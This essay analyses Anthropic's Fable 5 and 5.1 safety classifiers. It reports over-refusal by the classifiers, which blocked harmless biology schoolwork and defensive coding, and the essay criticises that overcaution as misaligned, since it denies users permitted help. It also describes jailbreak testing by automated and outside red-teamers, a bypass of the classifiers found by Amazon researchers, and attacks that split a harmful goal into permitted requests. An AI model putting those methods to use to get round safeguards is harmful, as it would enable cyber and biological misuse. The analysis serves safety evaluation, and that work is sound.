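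The example shows that the second step of the argument is ambiguous. A jailbreak that goes "only a little way" could be one that unlocks something barely dangerous, which is how Anthropic pictures a minor jailbreak. It could also be one that slightly lowers the score of a request that remains fully dangerous, as in the table. A clever disguise could give a very dangerous request a very low score, and then a wide margin would not stop it. The argument works only if dangerous requests are hard to disguise, and the only way to find out whether they are is to attack the system.

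### Attacks on Fable 5.1

Anthropic published a set of such tests with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The classifiers caught every undisguised test request from the prohibited and high-risk tiers. They also fired consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. An attacker who doesn't try to evade the classifiers therefore gains almost nothing by choosing Fable 5.1 over Opus 4.8.

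In the next test, an AI model with no safety training played a human attacker. It could call the protected model up to 400 times in a session, learned when a request had been blocked, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each session took place in an isolated computer environment, where a program checked whether the attacker had achieved a specific goal, such as encrypting a victim's files as ransomware does, stealing data, exploiting known flaws or making software copy itself. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

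This is a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts, because the attacker can adapt. But the result is weak evidence about the margin's effect, because Anthropic changed the model, the classifiers and the policy between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A stronger classifier with a narrow margin might have produced the same result. To isolate the margin, Anthropic would have to run the same attacker against the same classifier at two thresholds.

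Three outside companies also attacked Fable 5.1:

| Tester | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, on tasks that required an exploit for a publicly documented flaw | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
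| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 code files, each with a known flaw | Fable 5.1 identified flaws and sometimes demonstrated them, as the policy allows, but produced no working exploit |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker asking 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on 2 dual-use questions and on no harmful ones |

These results fit the claim that jailbreaks tend to work on less dangerous requests first, since Gray Swan's only two successes were on dual-use questions. However, the difference between 2 successes out of 100 and none out of 100 could easily be chance, so the test can't establish that harmful questions are harder to jailbreak.

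A more basic problem is that somebody can split a harmful goal into permitted requests, which undermines ranking requests by danger. Each request is harmless by itself, so even a wide margin can stop the attack only by blocking ordinary work. Ten of the possible breaches in Trajectory Labs' sessions were of this type. Six of them produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable's help. If so, Fable added little to what the attacker already had, but the test did not measure this.

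Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking Fable 5.1 is extremely difficult, though not impossible, and says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. In Anthropic's example, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to turn into an attack and easy to discover. A universal jailbreak that a team spent months finding and then kept secret would score low on discoverability, and might well be rated "high", one level below critical. The absence of critical jailbreaks therefore doesn't rule out high-rated ones.

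### Refusing more and refusing better

Comparisons between models don't show that those that refuse more are safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 publicly downloadable models, measuring how often each refused benign prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a collection of prompts near the boundary between benign and harmful, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.032, where 0 means no correlation and −1 or 1 a perfect one).

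| Model | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is safe. Qwen refused far fewer benign prompts than Llama and was at least as safe. Airavata, a model for Hindi speakers, refused two in five benign prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

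But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, which refused more than three times as many benign prompts as any other model. The published figures for the other models give a correlation of about −0.4. That would mean that models that refuse more benign prompts tend to answer fewer harmful ones, although with so few models this could still be chance. The measure of harm was also unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI judges label every answer, and the judges' over-refusal rates agreed almost perfectly (*r* = 0.990), while their rates of harmful answers agreed much less well (*r* = 0.356). One judge found harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B ten times as often as the other did. Errors like these tend to hide a real relationship. The prompts were all in English, and the audit left out commercial models such as Claude, so the exact correlation deserves little weight. The individual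 cases of Qwen and Airavata are more convincing, because they show that a model can have low rates of both errors or high rates of both.

Experiments inside a single model seem to point the other way. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, strengthened refusal in three small models by changing their activations. They averaged a model's activations on 32 prompts it should refuse and on 32 benign ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction". While the model was answering, they then pushed its activations that way:

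*x*′ = *x* + *αr*

Here *x* is the original activation, *r* is the refusal direction and *α* sets the strength of the push. The researchers did this for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests too vague to answer and tasks the model can't perform.

Each version was tested on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The prompts were chosen so that the unmodified model refused 50% of each group. With a strong push in a general safety direction, Gemma refused every prompt. Llama refused 99% of the harmful prompts and 100% of the benign ones, and Qwen refused 94% and 97%. Most of the other directions had nearly the same effect, even though they differed considerably from one another. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, so that one version called the request immoral and another described itself as only a computer program. Removing the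 safety direction made the models refuse fewer benign prompts but also fewer harmful ones.

The experimental design exaggerates the trade-off. The unmodified model was right about exactly half the prompts, so its readiness to refuse was unrelated to whether a prompt was harmful, and increasing that readiness would add correct and mistaken refusals at about the same rate. In ordinary use, most benign prompts look nothing like harmful ones, and a mild push toward refusal might stop many harmful answers before it affected the benign prompts. The strong pushes in the main results also left almost no room for correct and mistaken refusals to differ. Still, Joad and colleagues found no direction that increased correct refusals alone.

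The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. The 21 models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which corresponds to the distance between the bell curves. Pushing one model towards refusal moves the threshold but not the curves, so the model refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones. When models with different curves are compared, one that refuses more may be more cautious or just worse at telling requests apart.

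Anthropic's tests of its own models show both patterns. Anthropic gave four models, without their classifiers, harmful and benign requests in seven languages. It tested each model alone and then with the Claude app's system prompt, a standing set of instructions, some of them about safety.

| Model | Harmful requests answered safely, without and with the system prompt | Benign requests refused, without and with the system prompt |
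|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

The instructions in the system prompt made every model's answers safer but also increased mistaken refusals. However, models that refused more benign requests were not always safer than those that refused fewer. With the system prompt, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many benign requests as Fable 5.1 but was slightly less safe.

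Widening the margin on an existing classifier should therefore give some protection against misuse, but it will also block more harmless requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic says it accepted the false positives on Fable 5 so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Blocking some harmless security questions is a small burden on users compared with keeping Fable from the public altogether, but a large one compared with using a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. A developer can lower a threshold immediately, but a better classifier takes time to build, so a wide margin makes most sense as a temporary measure.

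### What the tests can't show

Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing is less than two working weeks for one person. Anthropic's severity scale allows for jailbreaks that take months of specialist work to find, and a test this short could easily miss them. Some attackers do have months. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attempt break-ins at roughly thirty organisations.

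If Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions were a random sample, an attack that succeeded on none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. That might be enough for an attacker who can ask hundreds of questions.

Tests also cover only the attack methods that testers have thought of. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1's classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated attackers. If the attacker in the 400-call test works in similar ways, the classifiers have already been trained on attacks like the ones in the test, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

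Anthropic also hired two of the outside teams, judged Trajectory Labs' possible breaches itself and chose what to publish. It reported the four sessions that ended in a working exploit, which a developer interested only in good publicity might have left out, but readers can't see what else it found. Tests that a developer doesn't control are therefore a useful check. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories.

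Some misuse is discovered only after a model is released. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse right after it responds. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. Some of that misuse may have had nothing to do with hacking or jailbreaks, but it shows that a system that does well in tests can still miss a great deal. Because the assessment covers the whole conversation, it can also detect a harmful purpose that no single request reveals. Because it happens after the response, a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't deny the user an answer, though a real attacker will also have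 received one.

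## How the Fable 5 safeguards changed after a jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June after a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. It then loosened the safeguards in August, September and November. The safeguards already had a wide safety margin at launch. The jailbreak led to the new classifier, which blocked an even larger number of harmless requests.

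### The launch

Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release Fable 5 quickly. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but it still considered the result stricter than ideal.

In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That share includes correct blocks and averages over people who do very different work. A biologist probably saw the fallback constantly, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, while a novelist might never have seen it.

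Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It no longer trusted this approach, partly because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and partly because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Scientists use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the ability to make these predictions could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

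The cyber safeguards did well in tests before the launch. Outsiders who were offered rewards for finding jailbreaks spent more than 1,000 hours looking and found no universal one, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. These tests concentrated on clearly harmful requests, so they didn't show how easily somebody could get an answer to a request inside the safety margin. Anthropic believes that somebody then got such an answer.

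### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls (legal limits on supplying technology to foreigners). The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether or not they were in the United States. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

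The government cited national security concerns. A bypass of any kind would understandably worry officials, because Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have much the same abilities. But one report can't establish the extent of a bypass, and the government acted before Anthropic had finished reviewing the report.

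Export controls were an odd response to this danger, because an American intruder could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that the government's real goal was to stop everybody from using the models. This is his interpretation, not the government's stated reason.

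Anthropic spent the following two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it asked to demonstrate the exploit could do so, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In its view, Fable had only done routine defensive work that the safety margin should have blocked.

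These tests are good evidence that an attacker didn't need Fable to get the flaws and the demonstration that Amazon's researchers obtained. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained, because the flaws in the report may have been easy to find. A better test would apply the technique to code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's announcement includes no results from such a test.

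According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's praise covered the earlier safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past. Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view includes no measurements of how much the new classifier added.

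Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter against the restrictions, which they argued could slow down people trying to fix flaws before attackers found them. Stokel-Walker gives the example of Mozilla, which used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it then fixed in Firefox 150. This is a strong argument for giving defenders Mythos 5, but a much weaker one for giving them Fable 5, because its classifiers already blocked much of the work they wanted to do.

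On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The July classifier

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. This lack of detail matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

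The 99% is the classifier's recall on one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other jailbreaks, or even variations on this one. An older experiment suggests that a classifier can do much worse on unfamiliar variants. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, generated many similar prompts automatically and trained a classifier on them. Attacks of the kinds in the examples then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unfamiliar variants less than 1/15 as often. An attack that had worked half the time would now work at most about 0.2% of the time if it was familiar and 3% if it wasn't. Anthropic's figure is comparable to the result for familiar attacks, and its announcement gives no figure for variants.

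It is also unclear how much harm the new classifier prevents. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeated Amazon's requests might get much the same help from Opus, unless its own safeguards stopped them. The classifier therefore adds protection only if the technique could have got something from Fable that Opus can't provide. If Anthropic is right that it couldn't, the update made Fable less useful and barely hindered attackers. The update may still have been worthwhile in June, when Anthropic developed the classifier in close cooperation with the government and nobody could use Fable at all.

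Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is unsurprising, since debugging and looking for security flaws both involve searching code for mistakes. For example, a maintainer who asked why a program kept crashing might have received an answer from Fable in June but from Opus in July.

Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless requests the classifier blocked. Outside accounts show that people noticed a difference, but they don't measure the increase. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reported mixed reactions from developers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reported that many users were sure Anthropic had made the model worse. Within a day, an outside benchmarking company found that the model hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest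 tasks to Opus 4.8. This is evidence that the blocks affected demanding work, but benchmark tasks aren't a sample of ordinary requests, so a lower score can't be converted into a false positive rate.

The July update changed the classifier but not the policy, since Anthropic already meant to block the behaviour that Amazon's researchers had unlocked. For users, the change was like lowering the threshold, because the system caught more attempts to use the jailbreak but also blocked more innocent people.

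### August: biology

On 7 August, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards, which the July classifier hadn't addressed. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing across its products. The update mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework, and healthcare professionals who wanted help with clinical tasks.

Anthropic began by rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules for which content to block or allow. The company described harmless uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

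In Anthropic's test, the new classifier produced 85% fewer biology fallbacks than the old one. Suppose the old classifier produced 100 and the new one produced 15. If the new one still caught every harmful or dual-use request that the old one had caught, at most 15 of the original 100 were such requests. The rest were false positives, so the old classifier's precision was at most 15%. But Anthropic published no recall for either version. If recall fell, some of the 85 requests that no longer triggered a fallback were ones Anthropic still wanted to block.

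The update combined a better classifier with a narrower safety margin. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at detecting subtle differences between benign and dual-use requests, and the company's diagram of the change also shows the boundary moving away from the benign end. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to be more precise, but the policy stayed largely the same. The company had described blocks on harmless biology questions as false positives since the launch, and it continued to block dual-use research. It hasn't published tests showing how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from moving the boundary.

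Anthropic argues that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The August update came about two months after the launch, so that estimate seems fair. The early release benefited people who used Fable for subjects other than biology, and those with biology questions had to wait either way.

### September: cybersecurity

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. The software company Waxell quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, on average, than with the previous cyber safeguards on Fable 5. Waxell describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but some interventions may be correct blocks. For example, if 20 of every 100 interventions had been correct and the new classifier kept all 20, a 60% fall in interventions would cut false positives from 80 to 20, or by 75%.

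Axios also reported that the release had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is almost certainly the August improvement again, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Counting it twice would give a total reduction in biology interventions of about 98%.

Cyber interventions fell partly because of the decision to allow searches for flaws in source code. In a sample of real searches, Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive ones than Fable 5, and about as many as the less powerful Opus 5. It also blocked less of the defensive coding that the policy had always allowed, though still more than Opus 5 did.

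Anthropic also partly attributes this second improvement to the revised policy, probably because fixing a flaw resembles looking for one. While Fable blocked searches for flaws, requests for fixes were close to the policy's line and often fell inside the safety margin. After Anthropic moved the line, those requests were further from it. A developer can therefore reduce false positives on one kind of request by allowing a different kind.

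Anthropic also updated the classifier and chose a wider safety margin, though the wider margin alone would have increased the number of blocks. It didn't publish how much each change contributed to the 60% reduction in interventions. If half of all interventions had been on searches of source code, the new policy would have removed 50 out of every 100, and the other changes together would have needed to remove only 10 more. If these searches had caused only a tenth of the interventions, most of the reduction would have come from the classifier.

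In June, getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws counted as a bypass. Under the new policy, Fable 5.1 does this for anyone who supplies the source code, and it is allowed to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, though not working exploits. If Amazon's researchers were using source code when they found the bypass, Anthropic would probably now allow most of what they obtained. This fits Anthropic's claim that the behaviour was never very dangerous, but Anthropic also set the policy, so the policy doesn't independently confirm the claim.

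### November: Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing on the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

This step is the hardest to classify. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, so the main policy lines don't seem to have changed. That leaves better classifiers or higher thresholds as the main explanations. The new model could also have affected the result, because a classifier that reads answers as well as requests may react differently when the answers change. If tests on the same attacks confirmed Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before, higher thresholds alone would be an unlikely explanation.

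A stronger model can do more harm with each request that gets through, so equal robustness doesn't necessarily mean equal safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a biology exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their results without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If a missed biology request now does more harm, the threshold should be lower than before under the expected-cost rule. The increase in danger may be small, however, because no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz regards the results as a modest improvement on earlier models.

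### Why the percentages can't be multiplied

The falls of 85%, 60% and 55% can't be combined into a total because Anthropic measured a different thing each time. Multiplying what remains after each fall (0.15 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 2.7%) would wrongly suggest that blocks fell by about 97% overall.

| Update | What Anthropic counted | Where | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Biology fallbacks | Across its products | Fable 5 before the update | 85% |
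| September | Cyber interventions per session | Claude Code | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 | 60% |
| November | All blocks | Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork | Fable 5.1 | 55% |

Because the August update did not reduce blocks on cybersecurity requests and the September update did not reduce blocks on biology requests, a total has to track the two subjects separately. The November figures allow a rough estimate of each subject's share of blocks. If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, about three-quarters must have concerned cybersecurity, because 75% × 0.60 + 25% × 0.40 = 55%.

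Working backwards from that split gives the following estimates, with Fable 5.1's total set at 100. They assume every percentage applies to the same mix of traffic.

| | Biology blocks | Cyber blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 167 | 188 | 354 |
| After the August update | 25 | 188 | 213 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Fable 5.2, November | 15 | 30 | 45 |

Even on generous assumptions, the total falls by 87%, so about 13% of the blocks remain, almost five times as many as the multiplication gives. The estimate is still very rough because Anthropic rounded its figures, and small changes in them would greatly alter the split between the subjects. Claude Code sessions are mostly programming, so a 60% reduction there may not apply to people who use the Claude app.

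The traffic also changes in response to the safeguards. Biology students who gave up on Fable in June may have come back after August, which would increase biology requests and perhaps blocks. Security professionals who got access to Mythos in the autumn may have stopped sending Fable the requests it blocks most often. Either change would alter the totals on real traffic even if the classifiers stayed the same.

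None of these figures uses the June launch as a baseline, because Anthropic never published the increase in July. If the July classifier had made cyber interventions 2.5 times as common, a 60% reduction in September would only have returned them to their June level (2.5 × 0.40 = 1). Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so September's changes probably more than made up for July's, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

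## How over-refusal is measured

Anthropic's falling block counts don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. To measure that, evaluators have to decide what counts as a mistake, choose which requests to test, and identify which responses are refusals. Different choices can change the measured rate severalfold, even for the same model.

### Mistakes and intended blocks

Since only requests that the developer's own policy allows can be over-refused, the over-refusal rate is

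allowed requests refused or blocked ÷ all allowed requests

The count includes refusals that the model writes itself as well as a classifier's false positives.

Academic definitions of over-refusal usually leave out the policy a model is meant to follow. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines over-refusal as mistakenly rejecting a query that looks risky but is harmless. On that definition, refusing a penetration tester with a signed contract is over-refusal, even though Fable's policy requires the refusal. A refusal can also count as correct when the policy allows an answer. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but a test set might label a request for one as harmful.

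The policy-based definition lets outsiders check a block against a written rule, if the developer has published one. But it also lets a developer lower its over-refusal rate by prohibiting more. A company that banned all questions about biology could never over-refuse in biology, so the rate means little to readers who can't see the policy.

The definitions also differ on whether to count blocks caused by a deliberate safety margin. If Fable 5 blocked a student's question about natural selection in June 2026, the block was a mistake under the policy-based definition, but not under the one in Anthropic's September system card, which excludes deliberate blocks.

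Suppose a developer tests 1,000 allowed requests and its classifier blocks 30, including 25 that it blocks deliberately because they fall inside the safety margin. The over-refusal rate is 3% if the developer counts all the blocks and 0.5% if it leaves out those 25. The policy-based definition gives 3%, because all 30 users asked for something the policy allows. Reporting the 25 separately is still useful, because the developer could allow them by raising the threshold but would need a better classifier to fix the other five.

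### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

One common test uses prompts that contain alarming words but ask for nothing dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, the first test set for over-refusal, in 2023. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand and added 200 unsafe ones so a model can't do well by answering everything.

OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). Al Hasan and Biswas later audited 21 models and found almost no such correlation.

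In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran these sets and several newer ones on six models. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused in writing. Only Opus 5 had a substantial rate of classifier blocks, which are shown in a separate row.

| | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, written refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
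| Opus 5, classifier blocks | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest has become too easy to distinguish between these models. A refusal rate of 0.4% is one prompt out of 250, and 2.8% is seven. Even a model that refused none of them could have a true refusal rate of about 1% on similar prompts. The models still differ widely on OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of 1,319 difficult prompts, and on the newer FalseReject.

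On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 wrote fewer refusals than any other model, but its classifier stopped almost three times as many prompts as the model refused. Together they left 23.6% of the prompts unanswered, which moves Opus 5 from first place to fourth. Across all 7,664 prompts that Jordan used, some of them harmful or controversial, the classifier stopped 794 and the model refused 790, so a test that counted only written refusals would have missed half of the unanswered prompts.

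OR-Bench-Hard contains only difficult prompts, so Opus 5's rate of 23.6% doesn't show how often it blocks ordinary requests. The labels come from the makers of the test sets rather than Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic may have meant to block some of the requests that were blocked. The prompts are also public, so developers can train on them, which could lower a model's score without making it better at handling unfamiliar prompts.

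Asking each prompt once gives only a rough result. Jordan asked the refused prompts four more times, except those in the harmful sets. Opus 5 sometimes refused and sometimes answered 30 of the 297 prompts that had enough clear verdicts. This share is uncertain, because a looser rule for disputed replies raised it to more than a fifth for every model.

A model's system prompt can affect its refusal rate even more. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 biology questions, using four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by no more than 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by between 27 and 87 points for the three models from other companies. A published refusal rate may therefore not apply to a product that gives the same model different instructions.

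### Developers' own benign tests

A developer can write test prompts that match its own policy, which removes most of the doubt about labels. Anthropic's benign prompts cover sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of them by itself and 0.34% with the Claude app's system prompt. Anthropic switched off its production classifiers for this test, so the finished product might still have blocked some of the same prompts.

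Measured refusal rates for the same model can differ greatly. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of Anthropic's benign prompts through the programming interface. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), which tested the model with its classifiers running, reports 1,945 refused items on medical benchmarks. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, the classifiers blocked so many questions that only six answers could be scored. Three other models, including Opus 4.8, refused none of the questions.

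Anthropic's test is useful for checking whether a new model has become more reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects, but a later model can't improve on Fable 5.1's score of 0%. Each prompt is also a single message, so the test doesn't show whether the model would start refusing partway through a long conversation.

### Real traffic with a model as the grader

Written test prompts may differ from what people actually ask. To measure blocks on defensive coding, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It then used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions, and compared how much of this work different models' safeguards would block. The safeguards should allow everything in this sample, so every block counts as a false positive.

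The measured false positive rate depends on the grader's accuracy. Suppose the grader labels 1,000 sessions as defensive, but 20 of them are attacks. A classifier that blocks 1% of defensive sessions and 95% of attacks would block about 10 defensive sessions and 19 attacks. Its measured false positive rate would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. If it blocked all 20 attacks, the measured rate would rise to about 3%, even though the classifier would be better.

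The method can also underestimate false positives. If the grader keeps only purely defensive sessions, it leaves out sessions where someone fixes a flaw and also writes a program to demonstrate it. A classifier probably makes many of its mistakes in these mixed sessions.

The choice of traffic also affects the results. People who used Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may have asked for simpler work than Fable's users do. In its separate test of searches for software flaws, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. Those searches may look more suspicious than unflagged ones, so the measured block rate may be too high for searches in general.

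Many of these errors affect two classifiers similarly when both are tested on the same sample. Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 is therefore more reliable than either model's exact rate.

### Rates seen in use

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block. It also excludes refusals that Fable wrote itself.

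Counting fallbacks can also miss blocks. According to Anthropic, Claude's apps switch models automatically, but programmers who use the API directly have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, a blocked request ends in a refusal. None of the 1,945 refused items in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* went to Opus, probably because no fallback had been set up, though the paper presents this as contradicting Anthropic's description.

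Users can run their own tests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which names no author, took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice academic questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
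| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how muscles recover after intense exercise. Both are clearly harmless, so the test is good evidence that Fable's classifiers blocked ordinary schoolwork. Anthropic had decided to divert most biology and chemistry requests at launch, so many of the 43 blocks were intended.

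The 36% is much less informative because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, the rate would have been 57%. The tester included virology expecting blocks, so the 11 blocks there are doubtful examples of over-refusal. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between biology and virology could easily be due to chance. The test used one version of the classifiers, and Anthropic has changed them since the launch.

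A fixed set of questions is more useful for comparing model versions. *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can simulate environments in text, reports that Fable 5 refused 80.2% of its items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%. Determining whether the remaining refusals were mistakes would require checking the items against Anthropic's policy.

A much lower figure, 0.05%, has also circulated. It is the share of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged in the Sonnet 4.5 trial, including correct blocks, so it isn't an over-refusal rate and doesn't describe Fable.

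### Requests and sessions

The launch figure for Fable looks about a hundred times as high as the Sonnet figure, but part of the difference comes from counting sessions instead of queries. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests at random, the chance of at least one false block in a session of 50 requests is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

At 0.05% per request, the chance would be 2.5%. The calculation also works in reverse. If 5% of sessions contain a false block, the error rate per request depends on how long the sessions are:

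| Requests per session | Error rate per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 50 | 0.10% |
| 200 | 0.026% |

A developer that publishes a rate per session needs to say how many requests a session contains. A product for short questions and one for long programming jobs could have the same rate per session even if one product's classifier made mistakes 100 times as often per request.

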